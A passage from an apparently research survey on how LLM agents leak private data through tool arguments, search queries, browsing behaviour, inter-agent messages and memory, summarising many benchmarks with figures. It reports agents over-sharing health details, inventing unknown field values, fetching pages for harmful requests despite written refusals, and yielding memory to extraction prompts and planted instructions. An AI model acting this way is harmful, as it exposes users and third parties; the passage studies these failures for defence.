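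To compare calls, Li and Xu gave each one a privacy cost:

PC = Σ S(p) × E × N(p)

The sum runs over the private items in the call. S is an item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does.

In their example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name, street address and ZIP code. The name implies a health condition and scores 4, while the address and ZIP code are locations and score 3 each. The service is an outside company with no contract and needs none of these details, so

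PC = (4 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) + (3 × 1 × 1) = 10

If the location becomes "New York, NY", only a city is left. The service needs the city for the forecast, so N is 0 and the cost is 3 × 1 × 0 = 0. The weather company still learns which city the user asked about.

The calculation works only because someone has annotated the tool as needing no more than a city. Without annotations, Li and Xu's software treats whatever is in a required field as necessary. The location field is required, so the original query would also have scored 0. Something similar happened with 18 of the 73 tool calls in their benchmark, all of them emails or messages. The software counts the body of an email as necessary, so it doesn't penalize the panic attacks described there. A schema can require a field without specifying how much detail the tool needs.

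Li and Xu's software also rewrites calls before they are sent, deleting optional fields that hold private data and making other values less precise. On 307 calls from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a Claude Sonnet model, it cut the privacy cost by between 81% and 92%. A second version, which asks a language model whether each private item is essential to the task, cut it by 85% to 96%. Both figures cover only data the software detected, and its default detector missed more than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. When Li and Xu carried out 20 rewritten tasks on mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed the address. *ArguShield* (2026) also aims to enforce minimum-necessary disclosure. A later section compares changes of this kind.

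### Extra fields

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) came close to testing the prediction, drawn earlier from API design, that agents will fill broad optional fields. Seventeen open-weight models made bookings for a simulated user whose profile contained 12 personal details, including a health condition and a Social Security number. The user's standing instructions were to share only what the service needed. Each booking ran once with an ordinary form and once with two added fields that were marked "recommended" but that the service did not need.

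The two fields raised the share of runs that sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%, and the share that sent a sensitive one from 1.9% to 24%. Liu counted details anywhere in the form, including the free-text notes, so the increase can't be the same data moving from one field to another. However, the fields came with wording that encouraged the agent to fill them, and fields without it might have had a smaller effect. Agents were also somewhat selective, since one of the two fields was for a sensitive detail in 65% of the situations, which implies that agents supplied sensitive details a little over a third of the time when a form had a field for them.

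The ordinary form already accepted free-text notes, but agents rarely put anything sensitive in them. When they did, it was most often the health condition. Ticket descriptions in *ToolPrivacyBench* contained far more sensitive information. Liu's explicit instruction may account for the difference, or it may be that an agent can leave a notes field blank but has to write something about the case to open a useful ticket. If the second explanation is right, free text is risky mainly when the field's purpose is to describe someone's situation.

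Liu also tried hiding optional fields from two of the models. Over-sharing across all the booking tasks fell from 8.8% to 0.3% for Gemma 4 26B and from 9.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3.5 9B. The same filter removed customer reviews, some of which contained planted requests for personal data, so hiding the fields explains only part of the improvement.

Leading models of early 2026 had the same weakness when they operated apps through a phone's screen. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, on mock apps that recorded whatever the agent typed. Some forms had an optional personal question between two required ones, such as date of birth between phone number and gender. Other tests checked whether agents requested unnecessary permissions or retyped contact details into promotional boxes. Every model did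 worst at leaving the optional questions blank. The apps also recorded unsubmitted drafts, so some of the counted entries may never have reached anyone.

Some models fill a field even when they have nothing to put in it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a commercial people-search tool with 20 parameters, for tasks that needed three. One parameter was a pagination cursor, a code marking a place in a list of results, which the model had no way of knowing. Across 751 calls, two models always filled in a parameter whose value they could not have known, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, apparently as a wildcard, though the tool's documentation didn't mention wildcards. The average call used 5.4 parameters and the largest used 17.

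When the researchers showed the models only the three relevant parameters, the average fell to 3.0, and they advise tool builders to "expose fewer parameters". A cursor contains nothing private, so this is evidence about how models fill fields, not about whether they disclose private data. But a model that invents values for fields it knows nothing about seems unlikely to leave a field blank when it does have the answer. Because the models differed sharply, results from one may be a poor guide to another.

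### Missing values

A form can also require information that the agent has not been given but could find. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with web agents that handled job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Each agent received a short summary of the user's information and could also access more sensitive records. When the summary lacked a value that the form required, agents often searched the sensitive records for it and then disclosed other things they found there.

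The score for unauthorized disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent frameworks. It measures how much the agents disclosed about the user and other people, not the share of runs with a leak. When a value was missing, the part of the score covering the user's own data rose for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0% to 58% on product returns and from 45% to 81% on medical forms.

These comparisons used forms that the researchers designed to draw out extra information, so the rates don't describe ordinary websites. Their ordinary forms better show what happens when nobody is trying to extract anything. Agents working from the user's full records scored between 31% and 77% for over-disclosure on the ordinary medical form. But when they had a summary containing every required value, they disclosed nothing unauthorized on any of the ordinary forms, even though these also had optional fields.

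In the job applications, the missing value was an email address, and three of the six models made one up in every run. This kept the user's records private but ruined the application. In travel booking, the effect reversed for several models, which left the optional fields blank when a value was missing and disclosed more when they had everything they needed. An agent can also ask the user for the missing value. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers, includes a run in which the agent reached a required question that the user had not answered, asked what to write, entered the reply word for word and submitted the form.

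### Misjudged need or a perceived request

A model might disclose too much private data because it misjudges what the tool needs, or because it treats every visible field as a request. The cause matters to tool designers because clearer descriptions should help with the first problem, while the second requires fewer fields.

The weather query is better explained by the agent misjudging how much information was needed. The location field had to contain something, and the agent chose the right field but gave too much detail. The agent also had to fill in the calendar title and the ticket descriptions, so none of these cases involved a surplus field that it could have left empty.

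Liu's booking forms are the best evidence that agents treat fields as requests. The same models, with the same instructions, rarely sent unneeded details until a form had fields for them. But a model could reasonably infer from the word "recommended" that the service had some use for the answer, in which case the form's wording caused it to misjudge what was needed. The people-search results are harder to explain that way, because a made-up cursor can't help a search.

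Tang and colleagues argue that a bias towards completing forms explains their results better than confusion about access does. The agent already has the value, can see the field, and could finish the task without filling it in. This makes confusion about access unlikely, but the agent might still fill in the field because it believes a clinic needs a patient's date of birth.

Other results suggest that agents don't treat every field as a request for data. Five of the twelve models in *SilentProbe* never filled in a value they could not have known, and Liu's agents left most of the sensitive fields blank. When Cheong and colleagues' agents had a complete summary, they ignored optional fields that they could have filled only by searching the user's records. A field may lead an agent to transmit private data mainly when the data is already in the model's context, as Dana's diagnosis is.

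Privacy instructions more than halved the number of calls in which GPT-4o over-shared, even though the tools and their fields stayed the same. This suggests that GPT-4o could often tell which items were unnecessary but had been including them anyway, although the examples in the instructions may instead have taught it what such tools need. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and either explanation could account for that.

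Both failures can occur in a single call. In another of Li and Xu's weather requests, a model filled the location field with the full street address of a clinic in Cleveland and wrote "cardiology appointment at 2pm" in a field called `context`. The forecast needed a location, but not one that precise, and it did not need the `context` field at all.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding an optional field to Dana's hotel-booking tool, described as one the hotel never reads. In a separate copy of the run, the researcher would ask the model which facts the hotel needs. A model that leaves the epilepsy off that list but still writes it in the field is treating the field as a request. Deleting the field would probably fix that. Deleting it would help much less if the model puts the epilepsy on the list, because the model could write it in any remaining text field.

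## Search tools: queries that carry private or harmful content

A search tool usually has a single text field, and the agent has to write something useful in it, whereas it can leave an optional field on a booking form blank. The text goes to the search company, and perhaps also to a proxy or browser extension that logs traffic. One query may reveal very little, but an agent on a long task sends many, and anyone who keeps the log can read them together.

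### How harmless queries add up

In an invented example, Dana's assistant plans the rest of her trip and sends three queries from the same account:

1. "Lisbon hotels ground floor close to hospital"
2. "Lisbon concerts June no strobe lighting"
3. "late flight lost sleep how to recover by morning"

None of them mentions epilepsy, and plenty of people could have sent any one of them. But flashing lights and lost sleep can both trigger seizures, so the three together suggest a diagnosis. An observer could combine them with Bayes' rule:

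odds after three queries = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more likely a person with epilepsy is to send that query than a person without it. Suppose that 1 in 100 users has epilepsy, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and that the three values are 5, 20 and 4. The second query alone would raise the probability to about 17%, and either of the others alone would raise it to 5% at most. Together, the three queries raise the odds to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. The calculation treats the queries as otherwise unrelated, which may be wrong. For example, someone with migraines might also send all three, in which case 80% would be too high.

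This is known as the mosaic effect. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured it in research agents that could search both the web and fictional companies' private documents. The agents worked through 1,001 chains of questions, in which each answer supplied a detail for the next question. In one chain, an agent searches the web twice for a grocer's online traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in an internal document. Its next web query is about something else but includes "15%", so an observer can guess that this was the growth figure.

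The observer in the experiment was another language model that saw only the web queries, in order. It tried to answer a list of questions about the private documents and, separately, to state facts about the company without seeing any questions. A run counted as a leak if any answer or statement was at least partly right. The last column below counts only runs in which the observer got a private fact fully right without seeing any questions.

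| Model | Chains solved | Runs that leaked | Runs that leaked with a privacy prompt | Private fact stated unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 39.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 14.6% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

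The second column of figures probably overstates what a search company could learn, because a real observer would not have a list of the right questions. The tasks also make leaks more likely. When Gurung and colleagues built a question that led from one document to another, they had a model write two or three web queries for it, and they kept the question only if at least one query contained the linking detail. They describe the set-up as a stress test. But a better observer finds more leaks. On one set of Qwen3-4B runs, the usual observer found leaks in 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52%.

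### Whether the search needed the private detail

An agent may include private details that its search doesn't need. Gurung and colleagues used software to edit Qwen3-4B's web queries before they went out. The software deleted the company's name and any names, dates and figures the agent had seen in the private documents. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 11.6%, while the share of chains solved barely changed (48.8% against 48.7%). Deleting every name, date and figure, whatever its source, cut leakage to 3.8% but also cut success to 42.5%.

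So most of the leakage came from details the searches didn't need, even though the researchers had selected questions that made models likely to include them. The searches ran on a fixed collection of web pages, and vaguer queries might do worse on the live web. But of the models compared, Gemma solved the most chains and leaked the least, which also suggests that most of these details were unnecessary.

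Training can make the problem worse. When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to find the right documents, it solved 59.3% of the chains but leaked in 51.8% of runs, and its web queries per chain rose from 3.8 to 7.4. They then trained another copy with a penalty for leaking. A small classifier estimated the probability P that a set of queries would leak something, and the penalty for each new batch of queries was the larger of two costs:

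direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

combined cost = max(0, P(recent batches with the new one) − max(P(recent batches without it), 0.5))

The combined cost detects a batch that seems harmless on its own but is revealing when combined with earlier ones. Suppose P is 0.2 for the new batch, 0.4 for the earlier ones and 0.9 for all of them together. The direct cost is zero, but the combined cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

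The copy trained with this penalty solved 58.1% of the chains and leaked in 6.5% of runs, compared with 15.1% under the direct penalty alone. The model still sent more web queries than it had before any training (5.1 per chain), but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.

The privacy prompt worked less well, and mostly by reducing the number of web searches. It described how the models' queries could leak information. If the leaks had happened only because the models weren't informed that queries go to an outside party, the prompt should have largely stopped them. It came close with Gemma but made no difference to StepFun.

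A cleaner test would apply the sink half of the label-by-sink test to search. Dana's assistant would search the same pages with the same tool in every run. In some runs it would read in its context that the index and the log are on her own computer, and in others that an outside company keeps the queries.

### Clicks and filters

Some agents search by operating a website, where they also click, scroll and tick filters. The site can log all of this. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLAGE*, sort such disclosures by channel (typed content or behaviour) and by directness (explicit or implicit). Dana's assistant could reveal her condition in all four ways while looking for a hotel:

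| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Types "hotel for guest with epilepsy" | Types "hotel near seizure clinic" |
| Behaviour | Ticks a filter labelled "epilepsy support" | Opens one listing after another beside a hospital |

Roh and colleagues gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each prompt mixed facts that the task needed with facts that it did not. A shopper looking for glucose test strips, for example, might also mention a divorce. Three OpenAI models ran every task in two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, for 1,080 runs in all. A language model then checked each action for irrelevant facts. These are the numbers of disclosures by GPT-4o in Browser-Use, over 90 tasks on each site:

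| Site | Typed, explicit | Behaviour, explicit | Typed, implicit | Behaviour, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 182 | 905 | 325 | 45 |
| eBay | 58 | 28 | 62 | 58 |

Roh and colleagues conclude that agents disclose five times as much through behaviour as through typed text. That ratio comes from the Browser-Use agent's explicit disclosures on Amazon. With implicit disclosures included, the agent made 950 through behaviour and 507 through text, a ratio of less than two to one, and on eBay it disclosed more through text (120 to 86). AutoGen fits the conclusion better, with 223 explicit disclosures through behaviour and 4 through text on Amazon, and 342 and 46 on eBay. The totals include trivial facts, such as a preference for Bluetooth, so they don't measure serious breaches. Still, someone who monitored only what the Browser-Use agent typed on Amazon would have missed about two-thirds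 of its disclosures.

In a small trial with 13 of the invented shoppers, an instruction not to use irrelevant information increased disclosures from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. Removing the irrelevant facts from the prompt worked much better. Browser-Use agents then completed more tasks in five of six settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, although the agents reported their own success. The shopping agents therefore didn't need to disclose these facts, just as the research agents didn't need to name the company.

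### Fetching a page for a harmful purpose

*Before Retrieval Begins* tested seven open-weight models with a tool that fetches the web page at a given address. Each of 296 harmful requests named a real page on its topic and asked the model to use it. A matching harmless request asked for a summary of the same page. In both cases the tool call sends the same text, the page's address, so only the purpose differs.

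On average, the models fetched the page for 62% of the harmful requests, ranging from 8% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and for 95% to 100% of the harmless ones. Three proprietary models fetched the page less often for harmful requests, at 44% for GPT-4.1, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 93% to 99% for summaries. When the harmful request gave no address, six of the seven open-weight models still made one up and called the tool, for 16% to 58% of requests.

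The models responded mostly to what the user wanted to do with the page. In a test that reworded parts of 147 requests, replacing the requested action with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the rate of calls by 19 points. Making the topic neutral raised it by 8 points, and removing words that asked for detail raised it by 7. Six of the seven models also fetched the page almost every time when the request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational aim.

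A model that doesn't call the tool can still give harmful answers. Mistral-7B seldom fetched anything, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to 60% of the harmful requests.

Of the calls that the open-weight models made for harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same mismatch with other tools. The search-tool study tested in two ways how closely refusing in words is connected to withholding the call. The first was to shift the models' activations along a refusal direction computed with no tool present, then subtract the effect of an equal shift in a random direction. Calls fell by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. The results for the other three models were unclear.

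The second, a small fine-tuning pilot, trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none involving a tool. Afterwards, harmful fetches fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and these models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. Training damaged the other four models to some degree. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one became less willing to fetch pages for summaries. Because each model was trained only once, the pilot shows only that learning to refuse in words can sometimes carry over to tool calls.

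A tool that accepts only an address can't show what a model would write in a search box. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions by searching, then examined the models' queries. Given a harmful request, the trained models refused about as firmly as before training and often searched for something safer. Asked how to launder money, for example, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the consequences of money laundering. But the trained Llama 3.2 3B wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, despite scoring 97 out of 100 for refusal.

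In Qwen, the activation direction that most affected query safety was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Shifting activations along the refusal direction changed the wording of refusals but not the content of queries. Refusal and query safety therefore seem to be largely separate, at least in this model.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for profiles of 30 real people who had consented to the study. Turning on web search cut refusals from 97% to zero for Qwen3 Coder, from 70% to zero for Doubao 1.5 Pro and from 10% to zero for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, refused every request in its deep research mode.

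### Do models treat search as harmless?

One possible explanation for these results is that models see search as a way to read, and so are less careful with it than with a tool that obviously sends something, such as `send_message`. They still take harm into account, at least when fetching pages, since all ten models in *Before Retrieval Begins* fetched a page less often for a harmful request than for a summary.

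The agents in *MosaicLeaks* and *SPILLAGE* mostly did not need the private details they leaked, since they did as well or better in most settings without them. Need may explain more of the harmful searches, because a model can hardly look up a dangerous procedure without naming it, or a person without giving their name. The profiling results are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues counted every declined request as a refusal, and a model without search may decline to profile a stranger simply because it knows nothing about them.

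Another possibility is that models search first and plan to judge the results later. This can be sensible, since reading about a poison does no harm by itself. *Before Retrieval Begins* can test this because it also scored the answers that followed each fetch. Among the open-weight models, 74.5% of these answers were harmful on average, so any later judgement usually failed. It worked better for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave a harmful answer after 37% of its fetches. But judging the results later cannot protect private data, which has already been sent in the query.

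Harmful answers after a search are also poor evidence of how a model treats the act of searching. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared models answering harmful requests alone with the same models answering the same requests as search agents. On one standard set of requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14% of the time alone and 27% as an agent, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed (9% and 8%). When software instead searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results, so that the model made no tool call, the 7B model's rate was 51%. The retrieved text itself seems to make the model less cautious, whether the model or other software ran the search. Consistent with this, blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers only from 36% to 31% in a version of the 7B model trained for question answering.

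Any tool might have the same effect. None of these six studies can rule this out, because none gave a model the same content with a search tool and with another kind of tool. Yang and colleagues list other tools as an open question. A general effect is plausible, since Rodríguez and colleagues lowered refusals just by showing models the tools for a harmful task. To show that search has a greater effect, a study would have to find that refusals drop more with a search tool than with a tool like theirs.

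## Messages to people and other agents, and writing to memory

Dana's `send_message` tool has a named recipient, but many agents also have channels with no named outside reader. An assistant may hand part of a job to a second agent, write to a store they share, or leave its tool calls in a log. What it writes there can contain information as private as anything in a message to Tom, and people outside the conversation may be able to read it later. If models are careful only when they seem to be addressing someone, they are likely to leak more through channels that look internal.

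### Seven channels in one system

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured leakage from pairs of agents in which a coordinator assigns work to a worker. They distinguish seven channels. In the examples below, Dana's assistant has delegated her hotel booking to a second agent.

| Channel | Example | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The confirmation written when the job is done | 27.2% |
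| Messages between agents | The assistant's instructions to the booking agent | 68.8% |
| Tool inputs | The details sent to the hotel's booking system | 62–86%, depending on the model |
| Tool outputs | The booking system's reply | Not measured at scale |
| Shared memory | Notes that both agents can read | 46.7% |
| Logs | The stored record of the agents' reasoning and actions | Over 60% for every model |
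| Artifacts | A saved itinerary | Not measured at scale |

The figures for answers, messages and memory come from 4,979 runs, and those for tool inputs and logs come from 100 scenarios per model. The scenarios were invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each came with a list of private fields, typically 29, and the task needed about three of them. A channel counted as leaking if any of the other fields appeared in it, verbatim or reworded.

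Five models from 2024 took part. All of them leaked more often in messages to the other agent than in their final answers:

| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

In 41.7% of all runs, a message or memory entry contained a leak but the final answer did not. Checking only final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the missed share as 41.7%, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the final answer, so memory added no new cases.

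The paper classes messages and memory as internal, and reports that internal channels leak 2.1 times as often as external ones. But the external figure covers only final answers, even though the paper also classes tool inputs as external. In the smaller sample, tool inputs leaked in most runs, while final answers almost never did. The results therefore fit a division between the final answer and all other channels better than one between internal and external channels. Similarly, in *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its prose but put the real values in its tool calls.

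The size of the gap is uncertain too. In a separate test of four agent frameworks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the absence of attacks, but attacks made little difference in their main results, where messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs under the strongest attacks. In another set of attack-free scenarios, chosen to test defences, the order was reversed, with final answers leaking in 48% of runs and internal channels in 31%.

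### Does sharing inside the system count?

A coordinator has to give its worker some information, and both agents work for the same user. If Dana's assistant passes her whole profile to a booking agent on the same server, no new person has necessarily learned anything. *AgentLeak* still counts this as a leak. One of its definitions treats all protected data as unauthorized inside the system, although the paper elsewhere allows permissions to vary by channel. A typical scenario has about 26 forbidden fields, and revealing any one of them counts as a leak, so a detailed briefing will easily fail. The software also recorded only whether a channel leaked, so one stray phone number counts the same as a full medical record. Part of the gap in leak rates between messages and answers must come from the decision to treat internal sharing as a leak.

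El Yagoubi and colleagues say they measure violations of data minimisation, the principle that each part of a system should receive only the data it needs, and they agree that much of what they count is not a breach of confidentiality. They point out that European, American and Canadian rules apply versions of this principle inside organizations as well as between them. They also argue that internal channels are less private than they look. Systems log messages and store memory, so infrastructure providers may be able to read them, as may an attacker who takes over one agent.

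This reply justifies measuring internal sharing, but it doesn't show that the agents could have done without the data. One of the paper's experiments suggests that most of the extra data was unnecessary. In 120 scenarios, software masked fields outside the permitted set before they reached another agent or the memory store. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell only from 78.6% to 73.9%. Blocking all sensitive data, including what the agents needed, reduced task success much more, to between 35% and 65% in 50 scenarios chosen to study the trade-off between privacy and task success.

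A privacy instruction cut leakage in final answers from 48% to 19%, but in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. The choice of norm can't explain this difference either, because the norm was the same before and after the instruction. The models seem to have applied the instruction mainly to what they told the user. This is the paper's best evidence that models are less careful in channels that seem internal, although the test used only a selected set of scenarios.

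### Adding more agents

*AgentLeak* always used two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, adapted 485 of its scenarios to six arrangements of agents and tracked one protected value in each scenario. They kept the original permissions, so none of the added agents was entitled to the value. The table shows how often the value reached an added agent when Qwen3-32B ran every agent and nobody attacked the system.

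| Arrangement | Agents | Value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator, one worker | 2 | 0% (none added) |
| One coordinator, six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Everyone connected | 4 | 45.6% |
| Everyone connected | 7 | 44.1% |
| Everyone connected | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

A leak occurred somewhere in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios in each of the six arrangements, with or without attacks. The arrangement had little effect on whether the value leaked, but it determined which agents received it, and the connections between agents mattered more than their number.

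Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached an unauthorized recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. This is higher than the overall leak rate, even though their definitions should count every such case as a leak, so these figures need some caution. None of the added agents had permission to receive the value, so the experiment also doesn't show whether what the models sent depended on who would receive it. A fairer test would authorize some of the added agents and compare what the authorized and unauthorized agents received.

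How often the value reached an added agent depended heavily on the model. Across the five larger arrangements, it did so in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 35% to 50% with Qwen3-32B, 21% to 24% with Llama 3.3 70B and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's rate also varied widely by type of information. It forwarded account numbers, dates of birth and similar identifiers at most 3.7% of the time, but it forwarded confidential strategy 27.6% of the time, internal notes 36.4% and criminal histories 63.6%.

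*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, reports a similar result. Agents inappropriately shared 1.6% of the attributes it classes as personal, compared with 35.9% of the private attributes attached to other material. The second rate rose to 82.9% in a task based on the issue tracker Jira, which fits the earlier finding that agents leak private data in tickets. Both studies suggest that models are better at recognizing data that looks private in any setting, such as an identity number, than data that is private because of who would read it. Ogundoyin and Ikram put diagnoses in the second group, so information about Dana's epilepsy may get little protection.

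### How the software passes messages on

The framework that connects the agents can affect leakage more than the model does. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios, prompts and model in eight frameworks, and leakage ranged from 0.3% in Google ADK to 43.4% in AutoGen. Four frameworks were above 20% and the other four were below 1%. Changing the randomness of the model's output didn't move any framework from one group to the other.

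Comparing AutoGen with LangGraph suggests one reason frameworks differ. In the two-level hierarchy, some added agents could get the value directly from the agent that held it, and others only through an intermediary. The table gives the share of runs in which the value reached an added agent.

| Route to the nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Through at least one other agent | 2.8% | 60.3% |

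In AutoGen, each intermediary has to repeat the value in a new message, and often one leaves it out. LangGraph keeps a shared state, so later agents can read the value without anyone repeating it. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation likely but unproven, since the frameworks also schedule and control agents differently. If it is right, a shared store removes the accidental protection that these omissions provide. Dana's diagnosis would reach every agent that reads the store, even if none of them would have chosen to pass it on.

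The wording of a conversation between agents also affects what they disclose. The researchers scripted the later turns for different purposes, such as handing over work, explaining a decision or asking for confirmation. Agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% of other turns. Office workers often confirm a detail by repeating it, and a model may do the same without checking whether the other agent already had it.

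Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for a version of the mosaic effect in 179,098 single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents where the value did not appear, and found no confirmed case. This differs sharply from the results for search agents in *MosaicLeaks*, but that paper chose questions that encouraged revealing queries. The messages between agents in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study were also more direct, and an agent that can state a value to another agent has less reason to reveal it through a series of hints.

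### Reading out a memory store

Shared memory leaked less often than messages in *AgentLeak*, but it can do worse when someone tries to extract its contents. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, sent prompts designed to extract private records to agents with four kinds of channel. For each prompt, let U be the set of private items the system retrieved and V the set an attacker could recover from its output. Over n prompts,

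complete extraction = (number of prompts with U ⊆ V) / n

any extraction = (number of prompts with V not empty) / n

The table gives complete extraction first, then any extraction. The last two rows use ordinary prompts for the same tool tasks, without the requests for private data.

| Channel | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5-plus | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
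| Retrieved documents | 21 / 95% | 20 / 98% | 0 / 80% | 0 / 80% | 0 / 80% |
| Tool arguments | 26 / 28% | 27 / 27% | 31 / 31% | 100 / 100% | 49 / 99% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 36 / 37% | 37 / 37% | 40 / 40% | 99 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Tool arguments, ordinary prompts | 3 / 3% | 1 / 1% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| Tool results, ordinary prompts | 7 / 7% | 1 / 1% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 2 / 2% |

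The memory agents retrieved past records that resembled the new request and placed them in the model's context as guides to the task. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, and the other operated a website. In both, the model worked from the private records while producing output that the attacker could see, which helps explain the high rates. It doesn't fully explain why both agents disclosed everything on every prompt, with all five models and in all five repetitions. That uniformity probably reflects how the researchers built the agents more than the models' judgement.

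The tool channels depended more on what the model did, because it had to put the private data into an argument or repeat it from a result. Models differed widely in how often they did so. DeepSeek almost always complied, while the MiniMax and Qwen models complied in well under half of the trials. GPT-4o nearly always put some private data in the arguments but included the complete set only about half the time.

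With ordinary prompts, leakage through the tools almost disappeared. Tool inputs leaked in most *AgentLeak* scenarios, but those involved long profiles and realistic paperwork, which gave the agent many opportunities to include too much. Huang and colleagues used narrow tasks and a store of only five items. They didn't run ordinary prompts on the memory agents, so those agents' perfect scores show how much an attacker could get from memory, not how much an agent would reveal without an attack.

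Exact matching also missed some leaks. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found useful private information in 100 of them, including 12 in which exact matching had detected nothing.

### What agents write down

An attacker can extract from an agent's memory only what it contains, so it matters what the agent chooses to save. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT may save memories at each turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of a session. Such assistants usually turn what they learn about a user into short statements and add them to the model's instructions in later conversations. A fact that a user mentions once, in passing, can therefore be in the context of every later task.

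Developers can tell a model what not to save to memory, such as health details that the user hasn't asked it to remember. Testing whether the model obeys would require checking what it saves, but *PersistBench* supplies a finished set of memories and tests how models use them. A researcher could instead tell Dana's assistant not to save health information unless she asks, have her mention her epilepsy while booking a hotel, and then check what the assistant saved. The test would also need a version in which she does ask, since an assistant that never saved anything would otherwise pass.

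Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, observed what agents write, though their tests contain no rule against saving secrets. They studied OpenClaw and two related platforms, whose agents run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and outside services. The agents store their memory in plain text files and reload it whenever they start. In 20 of the test tasks, a user asks the agent to investigate a problem, such as a failed database connection, and save the main findings. The agent reads a configuration file and may copy the password into its notes. Weeks later, an innocent request for a reminder of the findings can bring up the password again.

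The user asks the agent to save its findings, but the agent decides what those findings are. "The database rejected the password" would be a good enough note. Niu and colleagues report overall results for 60 tasks involving stored memory and settings, most of which include an attacker. On OpenClaw, the attack or leak succeeded in 10% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77% for GPT-5.4. These models read the same files on the same platform, so the differences must come largely from the models. But most of the tasks involve planted instructions, so the figures also measure how easily someone can mislead each model.

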